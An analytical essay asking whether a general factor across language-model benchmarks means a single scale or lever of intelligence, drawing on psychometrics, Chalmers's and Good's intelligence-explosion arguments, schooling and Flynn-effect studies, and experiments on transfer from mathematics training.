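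In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who designed the original ARC puzzles, asks whether human g is universal or a broad ability that is still fairly specialised. He compares it with physical fitness. People's results on different athletic tests would correlate, producing a "physical g factor", but that factor would cover only what human bodies can do, which doesn't include flying or breathing under water.

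### A strong factor in weak models

Models can have a strong general factor and still have low ability. Ilić and Gignac's general factor had an omega hierarchical of 0.94, higher than the mid to high 0.80s typical for people. Yet the language models they tested answered only 48.6% of the questions correctly on average across the 12 tests, and the median model solved just 8.6% of the school-level problems in GSM8K.

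Correlations don't depend on the level of the scores. If every model's score on every test fell by half, the correlations and the factor would stay the same. If every model answered every question correctly, there would be no differences to correlate and the factor would disappear, even though the models would be far more capable.

This can cause confusion about the term "artificial general intelligence". Most people use it for AI at roughly human level. Gignac and Szodorai proposed using it for the positive manifold, because people show a general factor at every level of ability. In their sense, a group of very weak systems could have artificial general intelligence. An AI system that designs its successor has to be good at that work, and a strong general factor is no evidence that it is.

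### The same test can measure something else

In a digit span test, a person hears a list of digits and repeats it from memory. For a language model, the list stays in the input while the model answers, so the test would not measure the same kind of memory.

The same problem affects tests of reasoning. Ilić and Gignac classed HellaSwag as a test of fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In one of its questions, a woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath. The correct continuation is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. A model trained on many similar stories may choose this continuation without reasoning about it. HellaSwag scores correlated at 0.83 to 0.86 with the three composites of knowledge questions, much more strongly than with the other two reasoning tests.

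This suggests that HellaSwag mostly measures stored knowledge in language models. Difficulty may also contribute to the result, since tests of similar difficulty tend to cluster. The median score was 82% on HellaSwag, 54% to 59% on the knowledge composites, and 31% and 9% on the other reasoning tests.

Psychologists have a formal way to check whether a test measures the same thing in two groups. They fit this model to each group separately:

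score on item i = τᵢ + λᵢ × trait + noise

Here λᵢ is the item's loading, and τᵢ is its expected score when the trait is zero. If the loadings are the same in both groups, the test has metric invariance. Strong invariance also requires τᵢ to be the same in both groups. Suppose λᵢ is 10 in both groups, but τᵢ is 50 for people and 80 for language models. A score of 90 then means a trait level of 4 in a person and only 1 in a language model.

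*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that without measurement invariance, researchers can't interpret a model's test scores as they would a person's. Ilić and Gignac had no human scores on their 12 tests, so they could not check for invariance.

Personality tests have failed such checks. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Dorner and colleagues, who gave three language models a questionnaire that measures five broad traits in people. The models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, and their answers did not show the five-factor structure. The questionnaire could still score well on a common measure of consistency. Although personality differs from ability, a test of ability could also give consistent scores in language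 models without measuring what it measures in people.

Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, makes the much stronger claim that human frameworks for intelligence are fundamentally incompatible with language models. Reddy gave leading models questions on reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and reading, and scored each answer twice, once by exact match with the expected answer and once by using a second language model to judge whether the content was right. The two scores correlated at only 0.175 across 1,800 answers. On the knowledge questions, every model scored 100% by exact match but only 25% to 62% according to the judge.

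A fault in the scoring is a much more likely explanation for this than the category error in the use of human tests that Reddy proposes. An exact match should be harder to achieve than the judge's approval. In Reddy's example, a full sentence naming Paris as the capital of France fails the exact match but gets the judge's approval, which is the opposite of the reported result. The abstract also gives the exact-match accuracy on knowledge questions as close to zero in one sentence and 100% in another. On the reasoning questions alone, the two scores correlated at 0.685.

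Reddy also presents a "theorem" that the general factor in language models depends on correlations in the training data, constraints of the architecture, sensitivity to prompts and the way models divide text into tokens, and that it has nothing in common with human g. Reddy gives no proof and no factor analysis of the scores, so this is a stipulation and not a theorem. The two factors may well have different causes, but showing this would require measuring those causes.

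### What would "twice as intelligent" mean?

A model's IQ score can depend heavily on the scoring method. In Reddy's results, one method gave Gemini 2.5 Flash an IQ of 121.4 and another gave it 80.7.

Like the ECI, factor scores have no natural zero or unit. Researchers usually set the sample's average to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. They could also multiply each score by 15 and add 100, as in IQ, or raise 2 to the power of the score. The table applies all three conventions to four imaginary models released a year apart.

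| Year | Factor score | IQ-style score | 2 to the power of the factor score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 115 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 130 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 145 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 160 | 16 |

The models are in the same order in all three columns of scores. But the fourth model's score is twice the second model's in the first column, 23% higher in the next and four times as high in the last. Progress is steady on the first two scales and exponential on the third.

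A factor model determines the spacing between factor scores only by assuming that each test score rises linearly with the factor, and the spacing between test scores depends on which questions are in the test. Suppose a new AI model solves everything its predecessor could, plus half of the medium-difficulty questions, none of which its predecessor could solve. On a 100-question test, its score rises by 10 points if 20 of the questions are of medium difficulty, and by 30 points if 60 are.

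The problem also arises with real measures of AI progress. According to Epoch AI, when the ECI was launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that relation held, a steady rise of 14 points a year would mean 2.8 doublings of the time horizon, or about sevenfold growth, each year.

Whether AI progress is accelerating therefore depends on the scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses the logarithm of the time horizon, which makes its growth approximately linear. On that scale, a time horizon that doubles at a constant rate shows no acceleration. Measured in hours, the same data would show acceleration throughout, because each doubling adds more hours than the last.

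Time has a natural zero, so it makes sense to say that one model can complete tasks twice as long as another can. Concluding that the first model is twice as intelligent would require a known relation between task length and intelligence, which a factor score can't provide.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, deny that general intelligence is a linear quantity. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and consider it more general when it succeeds across a wider range of goals and environments. They expect AI to be "strange" because its pattern of strengths and weaknesses is very unlike ours. It may be superhuman at some tasks, fail at others that people find easy, and make errors that few people would make.

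By this standard, people have narrow abilities too, because they can't sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that neither a bizarre mistake nor a high IQ score shows whether an AI system has general intelligence.

Their main argument against a single number is that any choice of weights is arbitrary. Suppose system A scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in vision, while system B scores 50 and 60. With equal weights, A leads 60 to 55, but if vision counts double, B leads 57 to 50. They also point out that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless systems can at least be put in a linear order from less to more intelligent. The scale problem shows that even an ordering would not be enough.

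The best reply is that one number may still predict performance well, whatever the weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that a single scale loses a lot of information only to the extent that abilities correlate weakly, and among language models the correlations are strong. Take two indexes, each the average of six tests, with no test in common. If every pair of tests correlates at r, the indexes correlate at

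6r / (1 + 5r)

At Ilić and Gignac's mean correlation of 0.73 between tests, two rival indexes would correlate at 0.94 and rank the models in nearly the same order. If the mean were only 0.2, the indexes would correlate at 0.6, and the choice of tests would matter a great deal. Zhu's results support the reply, since a plain average of 11 benchmarks predicted work benchmarks almost as well as three factors did.

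This reply works for current language models on familiar kinds of test. It doesn't extend to comparing a language model, a chess program and a chimpanzee, whose abilities may hardly correlate. The number can also predict well without having a natural unit or measuring a single capacity.

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) suggest that researchers measure generality instead of intelligence. They define generality as a model's average performance over a chosen distribution of tasks. This avoids assuming a hidden capacity, but whoever chooses the distribution still decides how much weight each task gets. They also argue that intelligence-style benchmarks predict practical performance poorly. In their charts, models that do well on ARC-AGI don't always do well in people's votes or on practical tasks, but they report no correlations. Holm and colleagues' Danish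 tests, however, did predict people's preferences well.

Two models with the same average can succeed at very different tasks, so Dhar and colleagues add another measure of generality, the reciprocal of the spread of a model's successes across difficulty levels. Under their formula, a system that solves every task up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder would score about 11 times as high on generality as a system that solves every task up to difficulty 10.

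## What does the intelligence explosion argument assume about intelligence?

Good made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass anyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

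Good's definition doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, because a machine that beats everyone at mathematics, writing, design and everything else comes out ahead however those activities are weighted. For the process to continue, though, the machine that this one designs has to be better at designing machines in particular, and the improvements can't shrink too quickly from one machine to the next, and the definition doesn't guarantee either condition.

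### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers (2010) sets out the argument premise by premise in *The Singularity*. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one about as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI. Evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people should be able to produce it deliberately. They could also simulate a human brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour.
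2. If there is AI, there will be AI+. Developers can usually improve a method such as machine learning, and the improved method will produce a more intelligent system. Brain simulation may be an exception, because a more accurate copy of a brain isn't more intelligent than the original.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++. This is Good's step, in which each system creates a more intelligent one.

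Chalmers allows centuries for the first premise to come true and decades for each of the others. The conclusion also depends on there being no "defeaters", his term for anything that stops capable systems from creating their successors, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build the next system.

Only the third premise requires intelligence to increase itself. Suppose AI₀ creates AI₁, the first system more intelligent than any person, and δ is the difference in intelligence between AI₀ and AI₁. AI₁ and every later system must then create a successor at least δ more intelligent than itself, so that enough steps add up to AI++. Chalmers supports this with his proportionality thesis, that when intelligence rises by some proportion, skill at designing intelligent systems always rises by at least that proportion.

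At this stage he assumes a measure that gives every system an intelligence value. The measure excludes speed, so a system is not more intelligent just because it is faster. The argument has the same scale problem as factor scores. He admits that if it works on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one.

### How quickly the gains shrink

Chalmers considers the possibility that a 10% increase in intelligence leads to an increase of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The table compares this with two other patterns. Intelligence starts at 1 in all three.

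| Generation | 10% every time | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … | 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.21 | 1.56 |

With a constant gain of 10%, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gain halves each time, intelligence levels off at about 21% above its starting level (1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × …). In the last column, the gain in generation n is 10% divided by n. Intelligence then has no upper limit, but it takes about 620 generations to double and about six billion to grow tenfold. An explosion therefore requires gains that stay large for many generations, not just intelligence that can always increase further.

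The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases will reach a limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude such a series because they require every step to be at least δ. That is correct, but the argument then depends on the premise that such steps will always be possible. Chalmers accepts that this premise is open to question. He wrote that the success of his argument may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and that he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his article focused on it.

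His evidence for the thesis is brief. He expects a 10% increase in abilities related to intelligence to produce breakthroughs that raise the next generation's intelligence by much more than 10%. As an example, he considers the difference in design ability between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and an average person would have designed nothing important.

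Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives the proportionality thesis the attention Chalmers had wanted. He objects that Turing is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so the example can't show that returns stay high over a long series of improvements. The example also shifts from intelligence to design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer. And Chalmers has no independent reason to call the difference in design ability small, because Turing's designs could equally be evidence that it was enormous. The example shows that designers can differ greatly in what they produce, but showing a proportion would also require measuring how much the designers themselves differ.

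Whether AI systems can have general intelligence is a separate question from whether that intelligence would grow explosively. Thorstad grants the first for the sake of argument but doubts the second. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A billion dollars of research produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Bottlenecks can also limit growth. If nine tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast but the last tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Neither point rules out an explosion, because designers might improve faster than their problems get harder. Only measured returns to AI research could show which happens.

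### Replacing intelligence with a capacity

Chalmers acknowledges that many people doubt whether intelligence is a single thing, and he cites Shalizi's essay on g. He therefore restates the argument in terms of any capacity G that can be compared between systems. He defines his terms as follows.

- A parameter is a function that gives every cognitive system a positive number. It measures a capacity if one system has a higher number than another exactly when it has more of the capacity.
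- G′(x) is the highest value of G that system x can give to a system it creates.
- G strictly tracks H if, whenever G(a) > G(b), H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b). Doubling G must at least double H.
- G loosely tracks H if, for every level of H, there is a level of G above which all systems exceed that level of H.
- G is self-amplifying relative to x if G′(x) > G(x) and G strictly tracks G′ in systems downstream from x, meaning those created through a sequence that starts with x and in which G always rises.

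The new argument has two premises: G is self-amplifying relative to us, and G loosely tracks some capacity H that we care about. If both are true, G and H will far exceed human levels unless a defeater prevents it. Chalmers suggests programming ability as G and some specific reasoning ability as H.

Suppose people have a G of 100 and can create a system with a G of 110. That system has 1.1 times our G, so by strict tracking it can create a system with at least 1.1 times the G of the best system we can create, or 1.1 × 110 = 121. The next can reach 133, and so on.

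| Requirement | Role in the argument | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparability | Systems have values of G and H, and ratios of G are meaningful | The scale has no natural zero |
| A starting point | G′ is greater than G for people | People can't create anything better than themselves |
| Proportional returns | G strictly tracks G′ | Gains shrink from one generation to the next |
| Lasting correlation | G loosely tracks H | Programming improves but other abilities stop improving |
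| No defeaters | Systems use their ability to create successors | War, shortages or a decision to stop |

A high correlation between G and H in existing systems doesn't establish loose tracking. Suppose H = 200 × G / (G + 100), and we observe five systems with G at 50, 75, 100, 125 and 150. The correlation is 0.99, but H can never reach 200, and raising G from 150 to 10,000 raises H only from 120 to 198. The argument depends on what happens at levels of G that nobody has observed.

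Chalmers relaxes the requirement. The relation only has to hold within some type of system that can keep producing more of its own type. G only has to track the ability to create systems with H, not H itself. For example, a better designer may be no happier but still be better at creating happy systems. Chalmers also allows two capacities to amplify each other, so G need not be the only growing quantity.

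### Does the argument change the meaning of intelligence?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea of an intelligence explosion in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 forum essay, objects that he uses "intelligence" in three senses: the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks people can do, a quantity on a single dimension, and skill at prediction and planning.

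According to the essay, Bostrom needs the first sense, a broad collection of abilities, to argue that a superintelligent system must be good at building AI, since building AI is one of the things people do. He needs the second, a single quantity like IQ, to argue that intelligence will grow exponentially, because only a quantity can grow in proportion to itself. Neither sense supports both steps. A broad collection of abilities may have no single variable that a system can increase, and a machine with a very high IQ might be useless at building AI.

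One commenter replied that the argument doesn't depend on a single quantity, since a system could improve several variables at once. That may be right, but someone would still have to show that the improvements feed back into one another.

Chalmers's restatement avoids the change of meaning, because the same G does the designing and increases as a result. Good could derive design ability from his definition, since his machine surpasses people at everything, but defining G as programming ability doesn't guarantee that better programmers can create proportionately better ones. The objection therefore doesn't refute the restated argument, but it shows why the proportionality thesis needs its own evidence.

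### Is a single dimension necessary?

The writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns, which people can't do, but it is worse than people at many other things.

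Kelly's conclusion doesn't follow from intelligence having many dimensions. If one system is better than another on every dimension, it is more intelligent on any reasonable weighting, and Good defined his machine this way. Kelly's better argument is that no such machine will exist, because engineers always have to trade one strength for another. The positive correlations between language models' scores are evidence against trade-offs so strong that gains in one skill generally bring losses in others. They don't rule out trade-offs within a fixed budget, since a developer with more compute can improve every skill and still have to choose which to emphasise.

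Kelly also found no evidence in 2017 that AI performance was growing exponentially on any measure. METR's time horizons have since doubled repeatedly, so at least one measure now shows exponential growth, although the shape of the growth depends on the scale used.

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) makes a narrower objection to Bostrom's equations, in which the rate of improvement equals design effort divided by the difficulty of improving the system. Davis accepts that Bostrom would call it a simplification to treat intelligence as a single dimension. But he argues that important conclusions depend on this simplification, especially that AI will pass quickly from human to superhuman intelligence.

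The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015) that Bostrom offered the equations only as illustrations. He had noted that one could represent a system's abilities in many dimensions instead. MIRI found Chalmers's version based on programming ability more plausible than Bostrom's. It also listed questions that this version leaves open, including how fast the process would go and whether other abilities would lag far behind. MIRI's reply answers Davis on whether an explosion needs a single dimension, but it concedes much of his point about speed, because nobody can use an equation to predict how long a process will take without a way to measure its main variable.

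Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI give a similar answer in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that intelligence is not a scalar and that AI may meet bottlenecks and plateaus. But they note that people far outperform chimpanzees even though animal intelligence isn't a scalar either, and argue that a similar gap could open between AI and people.

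The comparison between chimpanzees and humans supports Yudkowsky and Soares's point that a large, broad gap doesn't require a single quantity. It is not evidence for self-amplification, because evolution produced the gap without either species improving its own intelligence by design. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore defend the possibility of superintelligence, but the proportionality thesis needs separate support.

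### What would explode?

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI researcher Hutter (2012) mostly agrees with Chalmers but thinks he avoids saying what intelligence is. Hutter distinguishes an explosion of intelligence from an explosion of speed. If a simulated society and its surroundings all ran a million times faster, its members would notice only that the world outside seemed to slow down. If the members alone ran faster, they would have more time to think about each observation, which should improve their decisions, but perhaps only up to a limit set by the information available.

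Davis also points out that if one machine is ten times as fast as another, the slower one can do all the same things in ten times the time. MIRI replies that saving time can matter enormously. A researcher running a million times faster than a person would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour.

Greater speed can't make up for a lack of proportional returns, however. Chalmers imagines machines that take two years, by their own clock, to create a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The generations would take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, so infinitely many would fit into four years if physics allowed it. If the intelligence gains instead halved with each generation, intelligence would end only 21% above where it started. Chalmers points out that such a system could still have some of the same effects as a much more intelligent one, because it could do so much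 work in so little time.

Benchmark scores would mostly not reflect an increase in speed. Benchmarks usually count correct answers, so a model that gives the same answers ten times faster gets the same scores and therefore has the same position on the general factor.

Hutter also asks whether intelligence has a maximum. A formal measure that he favours averages a system's performance over all possible environments and always gives a value between 0 and 1, so intelligence on this scale can't grow without limit. If I is a system's intelligence on such a scale, 1/(1 − I) goes to infinity as I approaches 1, but Hutter doubts that this change of scale would turn ordinary progress into a real explosion. A maximum would still allow a large increase, since people may be far below it. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers agreed that speed and intelligence are hard to separate, but suggested distinguishing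 faster hardware from better algorithms and then stipulating which counts as intelligence.

### What a general factor would contribute

A general factor gives some support to the claim that capacities correlate. Language models that are better at coding are usually better at mathematics and science too. Chalmers needs the correlation to hold only within one type of system, and language models could be that type. If programming ability did amplify itself in them, the factor would be a reason to expect other abilities to rise with it, at least at first. But it can't show that they would keep rising at levels far beyond those of existing models.

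The factor also helps a little with comparability, because different sets of tests rank models in similar orders. But the proportionality thesis can't apply to factor scores until someone chooses a zero for them, because strict tracking requires ratios of positive numbers.

The general factor doesn't support the assumption of proportional returns. Imagine two worlds with the same language models and the same benchmark scores, all perfectly correlated. In one world, the best model can create a successor 10% better than itself, which can do the same in turn. In the other, the best model can't create anything better than itself. Factor analysis would give the same results in both worlds.

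In its reply to Davis, MIRI doubted that any number as informative as g would emerge for artificial general intelligence, especially in its early stages. The strong general factor in language models makes that doubt seem less justified, but MIRI's argument for an intelligence explosion never depended on such a number.

In his reply, Chalmers recalls a teacher at one of his discussions suggesting that Good's reasoning might apply to teaching, since a "superteacher" could teach even better teachers, who could teach better ones still. Chalmers doubts that a teacher who is 10% better can produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. Teachers who explain well may also tend to plan lessons and keep order well, and their scores on these skills might yield a strong general factor. That would make it easier to identify the best teachers, but it would give no reason to expect a teaching explosion.

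## Does a common cause of differences give a single lever of improvement?

A strong general factor seems to promise a lever, meaning something a developer can change in a system that improves it on many tasks at once. Getting from the factor to a lever takes three claims:

1. The factor summarises how existing systems differ.
2. A single cause produces those differences.
3. Changing that cause in one system improves that system on everything.

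The correlations between benchmark scores are good evidence that one factor can summarise the differences between AI systems. They are much weaker evidence that those differences have a single cause, since several other causal structures would produce the same correlations. Even if there is a common cause, it may not provide a single way to improve all the capabilities.

### Einstein and the number series

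In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) accept that differences in g could cause differences in scores across a population. Like Borsboom and Dolan, they do not accept that g is therefore a mechanism inside each person. For example, data on differences between people support the claim that someone with less g than Einstein would have scored lower than he did, but not the claim that Einstein himself would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent.

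Borsboom and his co-authors imagine Einstein continuing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He holds the numbers in working memory, tries a few rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. Intelligence is not an additional step in this process. Two people with equal g may fail the same question for different reasons, one because he forgets the pattern and the other because he can't rotate a shape in his mind.

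Height has the same effect whether we change one person or compare two. In platform shoes, Einstein could reach the same library shelves as a taller man. Intelligence might work this way too, but someone would have to show it. Borsboom and colleagues cite simulations in which some individuals followed a one-factor model over time and others followed models with two or more factors, yet a model with one or two factors fitted the whole population very well.

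The philosopher Weinberger objected that if g causes anything, then changing it in at least one person must change that person's scores. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, replied that a person's g is only their position relative to other people. If John is one standard deviation above the average and everyone else improves by one standard deviation, he falls to the average although nothing about him has changed. Borsboom found this purely relative reading of g unsatisfying, and argued only that logic doesn't exclude it. A language model's factor score likewise falls when better models join the sample, although the model hasn't changed.

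Developers can change a language model and test it again, which nobody could do with Einstein. If extra training raises all of a model's abilities together, a model that reaches a higher level through training should have the same pattern of scores as one that was already at that level.

### Five skills and one budget

Here is an imaginary case with a common cause and no general ability. Five developers have budgets of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 million dollars, and each divides its budget equally among five unrelated skills. Every doubling of the money spent on a skill adds 10 points to that skill's score and doesn't change the others.

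The developers therefore spend 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 million on each skill, which puts their scores 10 points apart and gives them a variance of 200. If luck adds a separate variation to each score with a standard deviation of 2, and so a variance of 4, any two skills correlate at

200 / (200 + 4) = 0.98

A single factor would account for 98% of the variance, and its only cause would be the size of the budget, but developers would still have to pay for each skill separately. In a second world, all spending goes into one ability that determines all five scores, and each doubling of total spending adds 10 points. The table shows what the developer with 20 million could do in each world.

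| Extra spending | Five separate skills | One ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 million, divided equally | +10 on all five | +10 on all five |
| 4 million, all on mathematics | +10 on mathematics, 0 on the rest | +2.6 on all five |

As with Thomson's many abilities, we can distinguish the two worlds only by making a narrow change, in this case to the spending on mathematics alone. Psychologists have long examined interventions in people's lives that are narrower than a whole upbringing, and schooling is one of the best studied.

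### Does schooling raise g?

Schooling seems to raise IQ scores. Between 1955 and 1972, Norway extended compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different areas. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) describes a study that used this reform to compare over 100,000 young men and estimated a gain of 3.7 IQ points for each extra year. But an IQ score combines many tests, so it can rise because g rose or because only some of the skills did. If schooling raised g, scores on every test should rise in proportion to the test's loading on g.

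Ritchie and colleagues checked this in 1,091 Scots who took ten cognitive tests at about age 70. Most had also taken an intelligence test at 11, and the analysis adjusted for those earlier scores. They compared three models using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which balances fit against complexity, with lower values being better.

| What schooling affects | AIC |
| --- | --- |
| g only | 53,515 |
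| g and two separate tests | 53,506 |
| Seven separate tests, but not g | 53,496 |

The model in which schooling had no effect on g fit best. One standard deviation of extra schooling, about 1.1 years, was associated with gains of 0.06 to 0.15 standard deviations on seven of the ten tests. The largest gain was on Logical Memory, a test of remembering stories. Letter-Number Sequencing, which involves mentally reordering jumbled letters and digits, showed no clear gain, although its average correlation with the other nine tests is 0.43, compared with 0.35 for Logical Memory. If schooling had raised g, Letter-Number Sequencing should have improved more than Logical Memory.

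The result is less decisive than the ranking suggests. The three models had almost the same comparative fit index (0.961 to 0.966), and when Ritchie and colleagues adjusted each test separately for the score at age 11, the best model's advantage over the mixed one shrank from 10 points to 2. The study did not randomly assign people to more or less schooling. Participants took the tests about half a century after leaving school, and the researchers accept that an early effect on g could have faded by then.

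*Contribution of IQ in young adulthood to the associations of education* reports that the most educated group scored 0.41 standard deviations higher on g in later life than the least educated, after adjustment for earlier IQ. This is compatible with the Scottish result because researchers calculate g from test scores, so their estimate rises if schooling raises scores on most of the tests.

What the finding means also depends on what g is. A 2020 review, *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, points out that if g is a trait that affects performance on every test, the evidence is against a direct effect of education on it. If abilities correlate because they help one another grow, as in mutualism, education could act only on narrow abilities, and the benefits might then spread. In the Scottish data, the benefits had not visibly spread to three tests of working memory,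 though ageing may have hidden some of the effect.

### Gains from one generation to the next

IQ scores rose by roughly two to four points a decade from the early twentieth century, according to *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*. Proposed causes of this rise, known as the Flynn effect, include better nutrition, medical care and schooling. A 2013 meta-analysis cited by Ritchie and colleagues found that gains tended to be larger on tests with lower g loadings, which is again the opposite of what a rise in g would be expected to produce.

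*To g or Not to g?* explains that some researchers therefore call the gains "hollow". Others reply that better living conditions allow people to specialise, so we should expect uneven gains. Gains have also been about twice as large in fluid reasoning as in acquired knowledge. This makes it harder to call them hollow, because solving unfamiliar problems is close to what most people mean by intelligence.

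In Austria, IQ scores rose between 2005 and 2018 while the positive correlations among the tests (the positive manifold) weakened. But *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* found no meaningful weakening among 204 Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers tested between 1992 and 2016. Most of their scores rose too, but the group was small and highly selected. Neither result shows whether g itself rose, because correlations don't depend on the level of the scores.

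The gains have also stopped or reversed in some countries. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* reports a fall in reasoning with figures, on a test that measured the same thing throughout the period. So which tests people improve on varies with time and place. The rise in scores across generations probably did not come just from an increase in whatever makes one person score higher than another of the same age.

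### Deep or contingent?

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce roughly the same table of benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities. Improving each one takes unrelated work, which developers do because customers want models that are good at everything. The budget example, with its five separate skills, describes a contingent world.

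The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else, while early large language models learned only to predict web text and still beat specialised systems at many language tasks. For today's models, Epoch AI finds slight evidence for the contingent world in Claude's mix of strong agentic skills and weaker mathematics. It finds stronger evidence in how much companies spend on specialised training material, such as simulated tasks for particular industries. Companies would have less reason to pay for this material in the deep world, though they might buy it and still find that the training carries over well to other tasks.

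The difference matters for forecasts. In a contingent world, Epoch AI expects AI to keep improving broadly, but only as long as growth and investment fund work on each ability.

Early language models succeeded because of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Larger-scale pretraining is the best candidate for a single lever, since more compute raised scores on many benchmarks together in the model families that Ruan and colleagues studied. But web text contains mathematics, law, code and gossip, so training on more of it resembles doubling the whole budget, which has the same effect in both worlds. Training on one subject is like the extra 4 million for mathematics, and several research groups have tried it.

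### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by imitating worked solutions written by a larger model. Another learned by reinforcement learning, in which it wrote its own solutions and the training made it more likely to write solutions like those that reached the right answer. The table gives average scores on three groups of four benchmarks.

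| Benchmarks | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, coding, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other tasks (such as conversation and following instructions) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0, but the four scores average 51.0.)

Both methods raised the model's mathematics scores by over 20 points, but imitation made it much worse at ordinary tasks, while reinforcement learning made it better at them. So the same training material can help or harm other abilities, depending on how the model learns from it. Huan and colleagues found a similar difference among more than 20 publicly available models. They suggest that reinforcement learning does less harm because it changes the model less. On mathematics problems, it shifted the model's word choices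 mainly towards logical terms such as "but" and "so", whereas imitation also changed many irrelevant words.

The gain in other reasoning is less general than it looks from the average. With reinforcement learning, the score on the planning benchmark rose from 10.7 to 65.4, which is two thirds of the group's total gain. The average of the other three benchmarks rose from 36.6 to 46.2 with reinforcement learning and only to 37.5 with imitation. Some of the improvement may also come from learning to answer questions in the form a test requires, since a model straight from pretraining has had little practice at this.

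### Which skills carry over?

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, also used reinforcement learning, but with four subjects instead of one. They trained each copy of a smaller Qwen model on 5,000 problems in mathematics, science, logic or puzzles, then tested it on all four. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
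| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Every kind of training improved mathematics scores nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Logic and puzzle scores improved a lot only when the model practised those tasks. Training on mathematics raised science and logic scores equally, while training on logic raised logic scores nearly six times as much as science scores. If each kind of training had raised the same single ability, the gains in all four rows would have been in roughly the same proportions, apart from ceiling effects.

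Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had already seen a great deal of mathematics in pretraining, so almost any practice at solving problems brought it out. On GPQA, a science test with four options per question, guessing would score 25%. The model started at about 10%, which means that it often failed to give a usable answer. After training on mathematics it reached 19.6%, still worse than guessing. That gain could come entirely from an even simpler change, which is that the model learned to finish an answer in the right form.

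Training on one subject could also undo progress in another. A copy trained on science lost 12.9 points on the science test after further training on mathematics.

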